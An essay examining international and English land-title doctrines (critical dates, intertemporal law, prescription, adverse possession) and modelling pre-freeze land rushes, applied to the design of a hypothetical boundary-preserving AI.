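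The case adds little to the doctrine of the critical date. The two countries asked the Court only which legal titles were in force between them, and it worked from the date of independence, not from the start of the dispute. International Law Blog's *The Notion of Title* (2025) describes independence as the critical date of the transfer and treats colonial title as evidence of what the new state inherited. Later conduct served as confirmation. In 1970, for example, Equatorial Guinea issued a decree naming the islets as part of its territory, and the Court had no evidence that Gabon objected.

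On the mainland, the Court upheld the line in a 1900 convention between France and Spain, even where Spain had run schools and kept a garrison on the French side. Those acts could not move the line without the approval procedure set out in the convention. The Court added that the two countries remain free to adjust the border to suit present conditions and the people who live there.

Judge Abdulqawi Yusuf voted with the majority but objected to the part of its reasoning that established title through a colonial power's displays of authority in occupied African territory. He thought this inappropriate more than sixty years after the United Nations outlawed colonialism. EJIL: Talk! adds that precolonial Africa is largely absent from the judgment. The objection applies to effectivités more generally, since they favour whoever had officials in the territory and kept records.

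### Takeshima, Dokdo and the denial of a dispute

A state in possession of territory can also deny that a dispute exists, which would leave no critical date to fix. South Korea controls the small islands that it calls Dokdo and Japan calls Takeshima, and it officially maintains that there is no dispute over them. In January 1952 the South Korean president, Syngman Rhee, proclaimed a line in the sea that put the islands on the Korean side. Japan protested ten days later, and in February South Korea replied by asserting its rights. Miyoshi, who argues Japan's side, concludes that the dispute had crystallised by then. On that view, South Korea's lighthouse, heliport, postage stamps and permanent guards, who arrived in 1954, would not support its claim.

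Miyoshi correctly says that denying a dispute doesn't make it disappear, as the Court held in a 1950 advisory opinion. He also suggests that South Korea must now disprove all of Japan's historical and legal claims, but that doesn't follow, because a court can find that a dispute exists without presuming that either side is right. Japan can't get a ruling on the date in any case, because the Court needs both states' consent and South Korea refused in 1954, 1962 and 2012.

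A date of 1952 would also leave Japan's earlier record intact. Japan incorporated the islands in 1905, issued permits to hunt sea lions there, and collected fees. Miyoshi treats Korea's silence as acquiescence and says Korea could at least have objected in writing. He reports South Korea's reply that Korea was under too much pressure from Japan to resist. Japan was then taking control of Korea's foreign relations, so Korea's silence seems poor evidence of consent. A critical date can exclude what a state did after its rival protested, but it doesn't correct for a period when the rival was in no position to protest.

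### Other weaknesses of the rule

Parties can get around the critical date by presenting later acts as confirmation of an earlier title. In Bahrain's dispute with Qatar over the Hawar Islands in the Gulf, counsel for Bahrain told the Court that Bahrain's continuing activities there resulted from its earlier title and were not the source of that title. This was one party's pleading, but it shows how a lawyer can put recent acts before the judges without asking them to count those acts directly.

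Courts have also given the critical date little weight or decided cases without a precise one, and Distefano gives several examples. A tribunal in a 1966 border case between Argentina and Chile said the notion was not rigid. Another, deciding between Egypt and Israel in 1988, used a critical period instead of a date. In 1981 a tribunal in a case between Dubai and Sharjah thought the date mattered only when it was necessary to establish exactly when a state had exercised sovereignty. Such flexibility probably helps judges reach fair results, but it does less to discourage land grabs, because a government thinking of building a pier can hope that a court will count it in the government's favour.

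Before the critical date, the rule rewards whoever acts first and quietly. A state does best by issuing a few permits and putting up a lighthouse without provoking a letter of protest. Its neighbour does best by protesting early and often, even over islands it has little interest in, because protesting takes almost no effort and it may lose the territory if it stays silent.

The rule also doesn't remove anyone from disputed land. Distefano cites the jurist Hans Kelsen, who observed that the United Nations Charter protects a state that wrongfully holds land against enforcement by anyone except the Security Council. The victim can't use force to recover the land, but its legal right doesn't weaken while it waits. Sometimes states agree on a standstill, as the parties to the Antarctic Treaty did. Britain and Saudi Arabia also froze the legal position at the Buraimi oasis while they arbitrated,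 but the arbitration broke down and a brief military confrontation followed.

### What a boundary-preserving AI could adopt

An AI that preserves boundaries could enforce its decisions, so a rule against self-serving acts would have more force if the AI applied it. But the courts' method of dating each dispute separately would not stop a rush before the freeze, as Ash and Birch illustrate.

Suppose Birch protested as soon as Ash seized the ten plots in 2010. In the Greenland case, the critical date was the day in 1931 when Norway issued a decree claiming the territory, and the court asked whether Denmark had a valid title just before then. On the same approach, neither the seizure nor Ash's farming since then would help Ash's claim, and Birch would get the plots back if it had a valid title in 2009.

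The 40 free plots, by contrast, were undisputed before the announcement in 2025, so each would get its own critical date when one country opposed the other's claim. If Ash began policing and taxing a plot in 2026 and Birch first objected in 2029, three years of Ash's acts would count, and Birch would have nothing to weigh against them.

The Court's reason for the rule suggests a better version of it. Judges distrust acts by a state that already has a claim to argue. Once governments announce a freeze, every holder has a claim to argue, even if no one disputes its land. The AI could therefore treat the announcement as a general critical date and give no weight to later acts meant to strengthen a holder's claim.

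The AI would have to keep the exception for normal continuation narrow. Otherwise, a state that had annexed one district a year for ten years could describe the eleventh annexation as a normal continuation of its earlier conduct. In the Minquiers case, the parties were continuing their activity on the same islets. The AI could likewise let a holder keep running what it already held without letting it expand.

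A general date would settle which recent acts to ignore, but not who was entitled to each holding at the time of the announcement. To decide that, a court relies on two parties who have each stated a claim and an identifiable moment when the claims came into conflict. Most holdings have never been disputed in this way. Others have been disputed for centuries, or belong to people who had no government to protest for them. Courts are also slow, even with two willing parties and good archives. Nicaragua's case against Honduras, for example, took nearly eight years.

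The test for effectivités would also need to change, because it counts only official acts. The Court gave no weight to Indonesian fishermen's traditional use of the waters around Ligitan and Sipadan because no government had authorised it. That may be reasonable when the only possible owners are two states, but an AI that also protects persons and communities would have to treat the fishermen's use as evidence of their own holding.

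## Judging old acquisitions by the law of their own time

Suppose the AI's register lists a district as belonging to a state that conquered it in 1850. Conquest could give a state good title then but can't now, so whether the entry is right depends on which year's law the AI applies. *Intertemporal law* is the body of rules for deciding which period's law governs a past act and any right claimed from it.

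When lawyers argue about how to judge old acquisitions, they still use terms set by the Swiss jurist Max Huber, who decided whether a small island belonged to the United States or the Netherlands. His award, the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Island of Palmas Case (or Miangas)* (1928), contains two rules that can conflict.

### Who owned Palmas?

Palmas, which the Dutch called Miangas, is an isolated, inhabited island about halfway between Mindanao in the Philippines and the nearest islands of what was then the Dutch East Indies. Spain ceded the Philippines to the United States in December 1898, and Palmas lay inside the lines drawn in the treaty, so the United States thought the island was American. When the American general Leonard Wood visited in January 1906, he found signs of Dutch authority. In 1925, after years of letters, the two governments agreed to let a single arbitrator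 decide.

Spain could cede only what it owned. The American secretary of state had written in 1900, about some other islands, that "if Spain had no valid title, she could convey none". So the case depended on whether Palmas was Spanish in 1898.

The United States based its claim mainly on discovery. A Spanish expedition had apparently seen the island in October 1526, but the reports mention no landing, and Spain told the Americans that it could find no precise record of having governed the island. The United States also relied on a 1648 treaty between Spain and the Netherlands, and on the island's closeness to the Philippines. Huber replied that the treaty protected places each side possessed, not places it had merely sighted, and that no legal rule gives a state an island because it is nearby.

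The Dutch based their claim to Palmas on having administered it. From 1677 the Dutch East India Company made contracts with princes on the island of Sangi, who held their lands, including Palmas, as vassals of the company. The people of Palmas paid tribute in mats and rice, and later a tax of one florin for each man over eighteen, with 88 taxpayers on the list. In 1896 the Dutch gave the island's headman a coat of arms, and a Dutch warship visited twice in 1898.

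The record before that was thin. The Dutch official who visited in 1895 believed he was the first colonial official to do so, and the islanders told him no ship had ever come before. But Huber didn't expect frequent acts of government on a small and distant island. He also found no recorded protest between 1666 and 1906 against Dutch rule in the area.

### Creating a right and keeping it

Both governments accepted the first rule, that a court judges an act by the law in force when it happened. Huber therefore asked what legal effect discovery had in the early sixteenth century. For the sake of argument, he assumed the answer most favourable to the Americans, that merely seeing land gave full sovereignty over it.

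The United States still lost, because Huber distinguished the creation of a right from its continued existence, which "shall follow the conditions required by the evolution of law". By the nineteenth century, the law required a state to occupy territory effectively. Spain had never effectively occupied Palmas, so its discovery could not prove sovereignty in 1898. If discovery had given Spain only an *inchoate* title, a provisional claim to be completed by occupation within a reasonable time, Spain had not completed it.

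Huber gave two reasons for expecting a sovereign to keep exercising its right. First, sovereignty carries a duty to protect other states' rights within the territory, and a state that does nothing there can't perform that duty. Second, national courts can uphold a property right that its owner never exercises, but no organisation above the states can do the same for them.

He awarded the whole island to the Netherlands. He added that the Dutch would win even if their evidence did not prove full sovereignty, because flags, a coat of arms and some acts of government were at least the beginning of a title, and a stronger basis for one than a sighting nobody had followed up.

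### Jessup's objection

The American lawyer Philip Jessup attacked the second rule the same year. As Distefano summarises the objection, almost no title could survive if it had to conform to each change in the law, and territorial claims would multiply. Wheatley (2020), in *Revisiting the Doctrine of Intertemporal Law*, explains that on Jessup's reading Spain lost sovereignty through the change in the law alone, without abandoning the island. A government could then lose territory without changing its conduct.

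Michael Akehurst, who wrote a widely used textbook, similarly argued that if old conquests became void because conquest no longer gives title, the English would have to hand England back to the Welsh.

Distefano replies that Akehurst confuses creating a title with keeping one. The modern ban on conquest governs how states may acquire territory, so it doesn't apply to an acquisition that was already complete. Later facts also support the title, so it no longer depends on conquest alone. Distefano similarly answers Jessup that what states do over time may strengthen a title instead of weakening it.

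This deals with England, but it only partly answers Jessup's worry about what later law might require of those who already hold territory. In Distefano's example, European powers acquired colonies validly under the law of the time, but the principle of self-determination, a people's right to choose its political status, later made those titles untenable. Holders across much of the world can therefore lose their titles under the second rule. Whether that is an objection to the rule depends partly on one's view of empires.

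Crawford (2019), in *Acquisition and transfer of territorial sovereignty*, lists three things that soften the rule in practice: other states' recognition of a title, their acquiescence in it, and the principle that courts don't presume abandonment. A state can also keep its title while doing very little. A French lieutenant proclaimed sovereignty over Clipperton, a remote Pacific island, in 1858, and France then left it alone until 1897, but an arbitrator still preferred France's claim to Mexico's. Crawford warns that requiring states to do too much to maintain a title "may encourage threats to the peace", presumably because a state that must keep proving its presence will send ships and build outposts.

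Huber may not have needed the second rule. He also held that one state's continuous and peaceful government could prevail over another's older, complete title. This is close to *prescription*, the gaining of a right through long, open and unopposed possession. Wheatley complains that Huber never explained how Spain lost its title or why the Dutch had a better one, but this holding looks like an explanation. If so, the Netherlands could have won even if Jessup was right about the rule.

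### The 1975 resolution

International lawyers returned to the problem in the Institut de Droit International's *The Intertemporal Problem in Public International Law* (1975), a resolution adopted by a private association of experts. Its basic principle is to assess "any fact, action or situation" under the rules of the same period. An act is over once someone has performed it, but a situation can last for centuries, and the resolution treats the two differently:

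- A rule on whether a legal act is lawful or valid applies only to acts performed while the rule is in force.
- A rule on an existing situation applies to that situation even if it began earlier.
- A rule on the continuing effects of an act, or on the content of a legal status, also applies when the act or status is older than the rule.

For example, a law abolishing slavery frees people whose enslavement was lawful when it began, but it does not mean that a sale made thirty years earlier broke the law of its time.

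The resolution doesn't mention that a right may lapse if its holder fails to maintain it, but its treatment of situations and statuses has much of the same effect. The legal scholar Ulf Linderfalk, whom Wheatley quotes, therefore seems to overstate the case when he says the resolution has practically nothing on Huber's second rule.

The Institut de Droit International also accepted that states may agree on a different answer, as long as they don't break rules that no agreement can override. It recommended that every international instrument specify how to handle such problems. The treaty setting up a boundary-preserving AI could include such a clause.

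### Chagos and the law of 1965

The first rule is less controversial, but a court applying it must know what the law used to be. In 1965 Britain detached the Chagos Archipelago, in the Indian Ocean, from its colony of Mauritius, which became independent without the islands in 1968. In 2019 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on whether the detachment had been lawful.

In Wheatley's account, Britain and the Court agreed to apply the law of the 1960s but disagreed about what that law was. Britain argued that self-determination became a legal right only after the 1960s. The Court held that it had become customary law on 14 December 1960, when the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on decolonisation. The resolution was formally a recommendation, but the Court thought it declared an existing norm. The right covered the whole of a colony's territory, so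 detaching the islands was unlawful at the time.

The Court also relied on a General Assembly declaration from 1970, five years after the detachment. It reasoned that it could use later documents if they confirmed or interpreted rules that already existed. Britain replied that it did not share the Court's approach and that the opinion was only advice.

Wheatley thinks the Court was right. He concedes that it would probably have found for Britain in the late 1960s, when Rosalyn Higgins was the only international lawyer who accepted self-determination as customary law. He reconciles the two answers with a distinction from the philosophy of time. If time really passes, a court looks back from its own present, and the best answer about 1965 can change as evidence accumulates. He would add this point to Huber's second rule, alongside the idea that new law can set conditions for keeping an old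 right.

Customary law consists of what states generally do and their belief that the law requires it, so the Court had to establish, among other things, what states believed in 1965. Historians do often learn later what was already true, but a declaration from 1970 is weaker evidence of beliefs in 1965 than of beliefs in 1970. Britain's objection therefore has some force. The case also shows that a holder can't be certain even under the first rule, because a government that followed the prevailing legal opinion of 1965 could still lose in 2019.

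Gussen's *Ratio Evolutionis*, which an Iowa law journal put online in 2025, goes further and argues that self-determination is the foundation of intertemporal law. Part of its argument is that the idea is older than modern international law. Its example is the Declaration of Arbroath, a 1320 letter in which the Scots asked the Pope to support their independence from England. The letter shows that the Scots claimed independence, but not that any law of the time entitled them to it. The article is more persuasive on the second rule's consequences for indigenous peoples. Colonial claims that haven't adapted become harder to defend as the law comes to recognise indigenous rights to traditional lands, for example in a 2007 United Nations declaration.

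### Whose law was it?

The moral case for the first rule is that people need to know what they own, because families build houses and states build railways relying on the law as it stands. Crawford justifies the rule by the need for predictability and stability, and Gussen quotes a blunt version of this argument from the legal scholar Manuel Gruber: "Regarding territory, there is little alternative to the status quo." Today's standards will also change. If people can undo an acquisition from 1850 by the standards of 2030, their successors can undo whatever replaced it by the standards of 2100.

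The objection to judging old acquisitions by the law of their time is that conquerors largely wrote that law, so this approach lets the people who benefited decide whether the acquisitions were lawful. Crawford notes that until 1928 a treaty was valid even if one side had signed it under coercion. States sold and bequeathed territory, usually with little regard for its inhabitants' wishes. Colonisers also used a theory of European supremacy to justify describing inhabited land as *terra nullius*, or land under no state's authority.

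Huber's award has the same flaw. The two governments had agreed that Palmas must belong to one of them, so independence was not a possible outcome. A missionary wrote in 1895 that the island's chief had refused to let a Spanish naval officer force a Spanish flag on him. Huber treated the story as evidence against Spain, but nobody asked whether the islanders wanted the Dutch flag.

Still, the old law didn't always favour the coloniser. In 1975 the International Court of Justice applied the law of the period to Spain's colonisation of Western Sahara. It found that the territory had not been terra nullius, because its people were socially and politically organised under chiefs who could represent them. An AI using the first rule should therefore check whether a conqueror obeyed even its own law. It would also need a reason for ignoring the law of the people who lost the land.

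### What an AI would do about 1850

The two rules lead to different instructions for the district conquered in 1850. The table assumes that the conquest was lawful at the time and that today's law includes self-determination and effective government.

| The district today | First rule alone | Both rules |
|---|---|---|
| Its people are equal citizens and want to stay | Protect the state's hold | Protect the state's hold |
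| The state rules it as a colony and refuses a vote on independence | Protect the state's hold | Don't defend the state against the residents' claim to independence |
| The state has ignored it for a century while a neighbour governed it openly | Protect the absent state, unless it has lost its title some other way | Probably protect the neighbour |

Descendants of people whom the conqueror expelled are a harder case. The modern ban on conquest doesn't help them because it concerns how land is acquired, but a modern right of indigenous peoples to their traditional lands might, because it concerns who should hold the land now. The outcome therefore depends largely on how the AI classifies each modern rule, and some rules could be classified either way. "No state may keep land it took by force", for example, could be a rule about acquiring land or about holding it. The governments would have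 to settle such cases in the treaty, or the AI could change boundaries by how it interprets the rules.

The valley seized in 1960 is an easier case. The United Nations Charter had already outlawed conquest, so the first rule is enough to condemn the seizure, but it doesn't settle what should happen to the forty thousand people living there now.

A powerful AI would also weaken one of Huber's reasons for the second rule, that no organisation stood above the states. The AI could fill that role and protect an absent owner's title indefinitely. His other reason, that a sovereign owes duties to others, would still hold, and it is the better reason for denying protection to a state that neglects or oppresses a territory.

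Anyone who keeps the second rule must decide whether the AI should follow changes in the law after the freeze. If it does, whoever controls lawmaking can dissolve a holding by adding a condition that its holder can't meet. If it doesn't, the standards of the freeze year become permanent, so an AI that froze the law in 1850 would still defend colonial titles today.

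## When long possession makes a defective holding lawful

Prescription can make a state's holding lawful even if the holding began without a right. *Adverse possession* is the counterpart for private landowners. Both work like a rolling baseline with a delay, but unlike a bare rule such as "anything held for ten years", they attach further conditions, and most disputes are about those conditions.

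### An island in the Chobe River

Kasikili, which Botswana calls Sedudu, is an island in the river between Botswana and Namibia. An 1890 treaty between Britain and Germany, then the colonial powers there, put the border in the river's main channel. The International Court of Justice decided that this was the northern channel, which placed the island in Botswana. Namibia also claimed the island through long possession. The Masubia, a people from its side of the river, had farmed the island since before colonial rule, and Namibia said that nobody had objected for almost a century.

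The International Court of Justice's *Kasikili/Sedudu Island* (1999) sets out the four conditions that Namibia proposed for prescription:

1. The state possesses the territory as its sovereign.
2. Its possession is peaceful and uninterrupted.
3. Its possession is public.
4. Its possession lasts for a certain length of time.

Botswana accepted these conditions but denied that Namibia met them. The Court agreed with Botswana, so it never had to decide whether international law recognises prescription at all. The conditions are therefore only what two litigants agreed on, and other states could dispute them.

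Namibia failed on the first condition. It argued that Germany and later South Africa had governed through Masubia chiefs, so the chiefs' authority over the island was the state's. The Court accepted that the Masubia may have owed allegiance to the colonial authorities, but it found that they used the island seasonally and only for farming, and that nobody had shown they were exercising state authority there. The British authorities in Bechuanaland, now Botswana, had also never consented, and they refused to accept South Africa's claim when it officially claimed the island in the late 1940s.

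In 1951 the local officials on the two banks agreed to carry on as before, with the Masubia free to keep farming, and each official put in writing that his side maintained its legal position. Bechuanaland even told its own employees not to plough there. Botswana kept the island in 1999 despite this tolerance. If tolerating the farming had lost Botswana the island, governments in Bechuanaland's position would have a reason to drive their neighbours' farmers away.

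### How Mexico defeated a claim by protesting

The Rio Grande forms part of the border between the United States and Mexico. After 1852 it moved south at El Paso and left about six hundred acres, known as the Chamizal, on the Texas side. *The Chamizal Arbitration Award*, a journal comment from 1911, reports that about six thousand people lived there by then. The United States argued that the border had moved with the river and, as a fallback, that it had gained the land by prescription.

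An American, a Mexican and a Canadian commissioner heard the case. The minutes in Wagner's *The Secretary of the Chamizal Agency to the Secretary of state* show that all three voted against the United States on prescription. The American commissioner did dissent from the decision to divide the tract.

The American claim failed because Mexico's diplomats had repeatedly protested against American control. The arbitrators accepted that letters were enough, since trying to take the land back would probably have led to violence. Mexico also brought its claim to a joint boundary commission in 1894, five years after the treaty that created the commission.

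Mexico's protests preserved its right to the land but didn't get the land back. The 1911 award gave the United States the part up to the river's 1864 bed and Mexico the rest, although the American commissioner complained that nobody could find that bed any more. The United States rejected the award. Texas congressmen then blocked a State Department proposal to recognise it, according to MIT's *Cascon Case USM*. The two countries settled the dispute only in 1963.

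### Fifty years by treaty

International law sets no fixed period for prescription. The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel, quoted in the arbitral decision *Williams v. Venezuela* (United Nations), thought nobody could derive a number of years from natural law, because the period depends on the property and the circumstances. States can agree on a period, but Kohen and Hébié (2021), in *Territory, Acquisition*, know of only one case where they did, the arbitration over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana, now Guyana.

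Under the 1897 *Treaty between Great Britain and the United States of Venezuela*, fifty years of adverse holding "shall make a good title". The arbitrators could count exclusive political control of a district, as well as actual settlement, as adverse holding. If one side's people were living on the other side's territory in 1897, the arbitrators had to give their occupation whatever weight reason, justice and the law required, even if it had lasted less than fifty years.

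Although the treaty set the period at fifty years, the parties disagreed about which years counted. In *Printed arguments Venezuela 1898 vol 1* (2023), a scan of its pleadings, Venezuela pointed out that the treaty required the arbitrators to establish what the Dutch and the Spanish had owned when Britain acquired the colony in 1814. Venezuela took this to mean that nothing Britain did after 1814 could count towards the fifty years. The arbitrators gave Britain most of the disputed land in 1899 without explaining why, so it is unclear what they thought of this argument.

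Venezuela disputes that award. *127th Anniversary of the Arbitral Award of 3 October 1899* (Guyana Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) states that Venezuela respected the border for more than six decades before declaring the award void in 1962. Guyana asked the International Court of Justice in 2018 to confirm the award, and the hearings ended on 11 May 2026. Guyana's attorney general expects a ruling by January 2027 (Kaieteur News, 2026). Venezuela wants direct negotiations, which Guyana rejected again in November (*Guyana rules out talks with Venezuela over Essequibo*, Jamaica Observer, 2026).

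Guyana relies on the award and treats Venezuela's long silence as proof that Venezuela accepted it. This is a safer argument than prescription. As Kohen and Hébié observe, a state that claims land by prescription implies that the land originally belonged to someone else, so governments rarely make it their main claim.

### Historical consolidation and the Lake Chad villages

In the second half of the twentieth century, some scholars proposed *historical consolidation* of title to get around the objections to prescription. Kohen and Hébié describe the theory as relying less on the passage of time and more on a state's special interest in a place and other states' general toleration of its claim. The theory grew out of a 1951 judgment about Norwegian fishing waters, whose limits Norway had applied for decades without opposition.

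Nigeria later used the theory to claim a group of villages on Cameroon's side of Lake Chad, some of them on dried-up lake bed. Nigerians had settled there, and from the early 1980s a Nigerian local government supported clinics, funded schools and collected taxes. The International Court of Justice (2002) rejected the claim. It called the theory "highly controversial", said no court had based title on it in any other territorial dispute, and held that nothing in the Norwegian case let occupation override a treaty. The court added that Nigeria's roughly twenty years were in any event "far too short".

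*Dissenting opinion of Judge Koroma* replies that the list of ways to acquire territory is not closed and that consolidation can take account of the same facts as the older ways. Koroma is probably right about the facts. But consolidation relies on toleration by states in general, so a small country might lose its land because distant governments didn't care who held it.

Since Cameroon had title under a treaty, the Court asked whether Cameroon had acquiesced in losing it. When Nigerian troops and officials arrived in 1987, Cameroon protested only about a few incidents, such as the takeover of a fisheries training station. But Nigeria first formally claimed one of the villages, Darak, on 14 April 1994, and Cameroon protested a week later. The Court found no acquiescence, and Cameroon kept its title.

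Kohen and Hébié conclude that tribunals look for abandonment or consent when they decide whether territory has changed hands. Pedra Branca, the island that passed from Malaysia to Singapore, fits this well. In 1953 the Malaysian state of Johor wrote that it did not claim ownership of the island, and its later silence also suggested that it made no claim. On this view, time matters mainly as evidence that the old owner has given up the territory. This also explains why, since 1945, a conqueror can't gain title by prescription just by staying.

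### Registered land in England

Domestic law can use a fixed period because it has a registry and courts to apply it. Under the Land Registration Act 2002, someone who occupies registered land in England without permission can become its owner in the following way:

1. The occupier possesses the land for ten years, intending to possess it, and applies to the Land Registry. (Unregistered land takes twelve years, as Devonshires' *adverse possession 10 years immediately preceding or any 10 years* notes.)
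2. The registry notifies the registered owner, who has 65 working days to object.
3. If the owner doesn't respond, the occupier becomes the registered owner.
4. If the owner objects, the application fails unless the occupier meets one of three conditions. The first covers cases where eviction would be unconscionable, for example because the owner encouraged the occupier to build there. The second covers occupiers who have some other right to the land. The third covers neighbours who reasonably believed for ten years that a strip along their boundary was theirs.
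5. If the application fails but the owner leaves the occupier there for two more years, the occupier can apply again and will normally succeed.

So a deliberate squatter usually wins only if the owner ignores the notice, or objects and then does nothing for two years. Exchange Chambers' *Supreme Court redefines the boundaries* describes this as a reduced role for adverse possession. An honest neighbour can win even against an owner who objects at once.

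The dispute in the UK Supreme Court case *Brown (Respondent) v Ridley and another (Appellants)* (2025) was about the third condition. Mr and Mrs Ridley bought a property in Consett, County Durham, in 2004. A previous owner had put a fence and hedge in the wrong place, enclosing a strip of land that belonged to their neighbour, Mr Brown. The Ridleys used the strip as garden and later built part of a new house on it. In December 2019, they applied to become its registered owners.

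But the Ridleys' reasonable belief that they owned the land had ended in February 2018, according to Hodge Jones & Allen's *The 10-Year Period Of Reasonable Belief For Adverse Possession Re-examined*. The Act requires at least ten years of reasonable belief within a period of possession "ending on the date of the application", a phrase that could apply to either the ten years or the whole period. A tribunal found for the Ridleys, but a higher tribunal held that it was bound by an earlier case requiring the belief to last until the application.

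The Supreme Court unanimously held that any ten years of reasonable belief during the possession is enough. According to Bishop & Sewell's *Brown v Ridley [2025] UKSC 7* (2025), Lord Briggs reasoned that the other reading would make the provision largely useless. People usually apply because they have discovered the mistake, and by then they no longer believe the land is theirs. The Court's reading gives an honest neighbour time to take advice or negotiate. It also means an owner who points out the error in year eleven may be too late.

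### Why have such a rule at all?

One reason is that evidence decays. Witnesses die and deeds burn, so a court that reopens a very old case may well take the land from the right person. Evidence can disappear quickly. At El Paso, less than fifty years separated the flood from the award, and the river bed had already been lost.

Security also encourages investment, and a deadline gives owners a reason to assert their rights while the facts are fresh. In a passage quoted in *Williams v. Venezuela*, the nineteenth-century jurist Henry Wheaton assumed that people naturally seek to enjoy what is theirs, and inferred that a long silence means either the claim was defective or the claimant has given it up.

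This inference fails when an owner could not protest, as Korea probably could not in 1905. The 2002 Act addresses part of this problem by barring applications for the land while its owner is detained in enemy territory and for a year afterwards, or while a mental disability prevents the owner from deciding what to do. Prescription between states has no comparable list of exceptions.

The rule also rewards people who take land and wait. Owners have to guard against them, which is partly why Osborne Clarke's *UK Supreme Court clarifies 10-year 'reasonable belief' requirement in adverse possession applications* (2025) advises landowners to inspect regularly for encroachment. Money spent on fences and patrols produces nothing beyond that protection, which weakens the investment argument. The rule also disadvantages anyone who deliberately leaves a forest alone, since that can look like neglect.

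The arguments from evidence and investment support letting the present occupants stay, but they don't justify excusing a deliberate taker from payment. A court could leave the house standing and make the taker pay for the land and the years of use. That would remove most of the profit from waiting, though it would do little for an owner who wanted the land itself. It also works only if someone still knows who the owner was, so it suits recent takings better than ancient ones.

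### Setting the clock for an AI

If a boundary-preserving AI recognised long possession, its designers would have to choose the required period, L years. Suppose that each year there is a chance *p* that someone discovers a taking and reverses it. The taker then becomes the lawful holder with probability (1 − *p*)ᴸ, as shown in the table.

| Period | 2% chance of reversal each year | 10% chance of reversal each year |
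|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 82% | 35% |
| 20 years | 67% | 12% |
| 50 years | 36% | 0.5% |

If the required period of possession is short, grabbing land can still be worthwhile after a freeze. Anyone who finds a gap in the AI's enforcement needs to keep the land for only ten years, and so does anyone who, like Ash, took land just before the freeze. Because of the freeze, the taker also doesn't have to defend the land during that time.

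A longer period helps much less if takings are hard to detect. If a taking has a 2% chance of being reversed each year, more than a third of takers would still succeed under a fifty-year rule. The AI should start counting the period only once the owner has had a fair chance to learn of the taking. A taker who kept the taking hidden would then never gain a right to the land, however short the period.

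Possession taken by force is harder to deal with, because if violence only pauses the required period of possession, a conqueror who has crushed all resistance can start accumulating peaceful years immediately. It would be safer to bar the conqueror from ever gaining title by waiting, and to give people born there later a separate right to stay in their homes, so that their presence doesn't strengthen the conquering state's claim.

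Landowners and states also interrupt a period of possession in different ways. In England a letter of complaint doesn't interrupt the ten years, so an owner has to recover the land, sue or give permission. Between states, a diplomatic protest has been enough. A boundary-preserving AI could let anyone, including a community without a government, interrupt the period with a simple filing, but require the claimant to bring the case to a hearing within a few years. Otherwise a claimant could keep a title in doubt forever by sending one letter a year. An owner who lets neighbours use the land should also be able to record that this is by permission, as the officials on the Chobe did, and lose no rights by doing so.

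The treaty setting up the AI must also specify whether years under the freeze count towards the required period of possession. Suppose the period is fifty years, and a neighbour has farmed across a boundary for forty-five of them when the freeze begins. If years under the freeze count, the owner loses the land five years later, even though the freeze forbids the owner from taking it back. That is defensible only if the owner can get a hearing before then. If those years never count, the farmer's family stays five years short of secure title for as long as the AI operates.

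Britain and Venezuela had a similar problem. In 1850 they promised each other not to occupy the disputed land, and in their 1897 treaty they adopted the fifty-year rule without stating how the promises affected it. An occupation that began in 1847 would count as fifty years if the time after the promises was included, but as only three if it wasn't.

One solution would be to stop counting years of possession at the freeze and open a single period for claims, perhaps ten years, after notifying everyone who, judging by the records, might have one. Holdings that nobody claimed in that period would become secure, except those taken by force or in the rush. A tribunal would decide the rest and could give the farmer's forty-five years some weight, much as the 1897 treaty did with shorter occupations. People who could not receive or answer the notice would need more time.

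## Estimating the rush that an announced freeze will cause

An announced freeze gives people two reasons to hurry. The first is that a ban will soon stop them from using something, so a fishing company fishes harder in waters that are about to close. The second is that the freeze will protect whatever they hold when it starts, so a state occupies a valley it has no present use for, to secure the right to it. Most of the measured evidence concerns the first reason, but a pre-freeze rush comes mainly from the second, so it helps to model that one first.

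### A contest for protected land

Economists would call the second situation a *contest*, in which rivals spend money or effort to win a prize. Corchón's survey *The theory of contests* describes a common rule for dividing the prize, under which a rival who makes a third of the total effort gets a third of the prize.

Suppose *n* equal rivals compete for free land that a freeze will protect, and that the land is worth V in total. If rival *i* spends *x*ᵢ and everyone together spends X, rival *i* ends up with

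(*x*ᵢ / X) × V − *x*ᵢ

Each extra unit of spending buys a little less land than the one before. The rival stops when the last unit brings in land worth exactly one unit, which happens when

V × (X − *x*ᵢ) / X² = 1

Equal rivals all spend the same amount, so X = *n* × *x*ᵢ. Substituting this gives *x*ᵢ = V(*n* − 1)/*n*², and total spending is

X = V × (*n* − 1) / *n*

If V is 100, two rivals spend 25 each, or 50 together. Five rivals spend 16 each, or 80 together. Each of the five gets land worth 20, so each is left with 4 after subtracting what they spent. Each would have kept the full 20 if they had all split the land without rushing, but a rival who holds back alone gets nothing.

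If a taking might not count, or if protection is a long way off, the prize is worth less today. With a 20% chance that takings will count, V falls from 100 to 20. If protection starts in twenty years and the rivals discount the future at 10% a year, V falls to 100/1.1²⁰, or about 15.

| What the rivals expect | Two rivals spend | Five rivals spend |
|---|---|---|
| Takings certainly count, starting now | 50 | 80 |
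| Takings have a 20% chance of counting | 10 | 16 |
| Takings certainly count, starting in twenty years | 7 | 12 |
| A 20% chance, starting in twenty years | 1.5 | 2.4 |

Ash and Birch had 40 free plots to claim. If the two countries were equally strong and sure that their claims would count, they would spend the value of 20 plots on claiming all 40.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the rivals are equal, choose their spending at the same time, and can't make a binding agreement to hold back. It also assumes that the amount of land is fixed, that effort produces nothing else of value, that each unit of effort costs the same, and that a taking that doesn't count is worthless. Finally, it assumes that nobody lives on the land. If people did, the harm to them would be in addition to the spending.

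Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. If the nearest plots are the easiest to take, so that cost rises with the square of effort, predicted spending halves. If outsiders can join, they will keep joining until a rival earns no more than it could elsewhere. With *n* rivals, each gains V/*n*² after its spending, so a prize of 100 draws five rivals if each could earn 4 elsewhere. If each could earn only 1 elsewhere, it draws ten, and total spending rises to 90.

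When two rivals value the land unequally, they spend less in total on a rush, but the one that values it more can gain from rushing. Suppose the free land is worth 100 to Ash and 25 to Birch. Ash then spends 16, Birch spends 4, and Ash gets 80% of the land. Ash is left with 64 after its spending, compared with 50 from an equal split without a rush. Corchón shows that a rush leaves one rival better off than an equal split whenever it values the prize more than about 2.4 times as highly as the other does. A state in Ash's position might therefore oppose measures to prevent the rush.

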